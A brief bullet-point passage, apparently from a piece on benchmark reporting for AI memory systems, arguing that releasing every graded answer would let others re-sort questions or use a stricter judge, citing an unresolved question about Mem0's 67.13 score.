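- Every answer with its mark, so that other people can sort the questions again or use a stricter judge. With those records, Bao and colleagues could have settled which questions Mem0's 67.13 belonged to.
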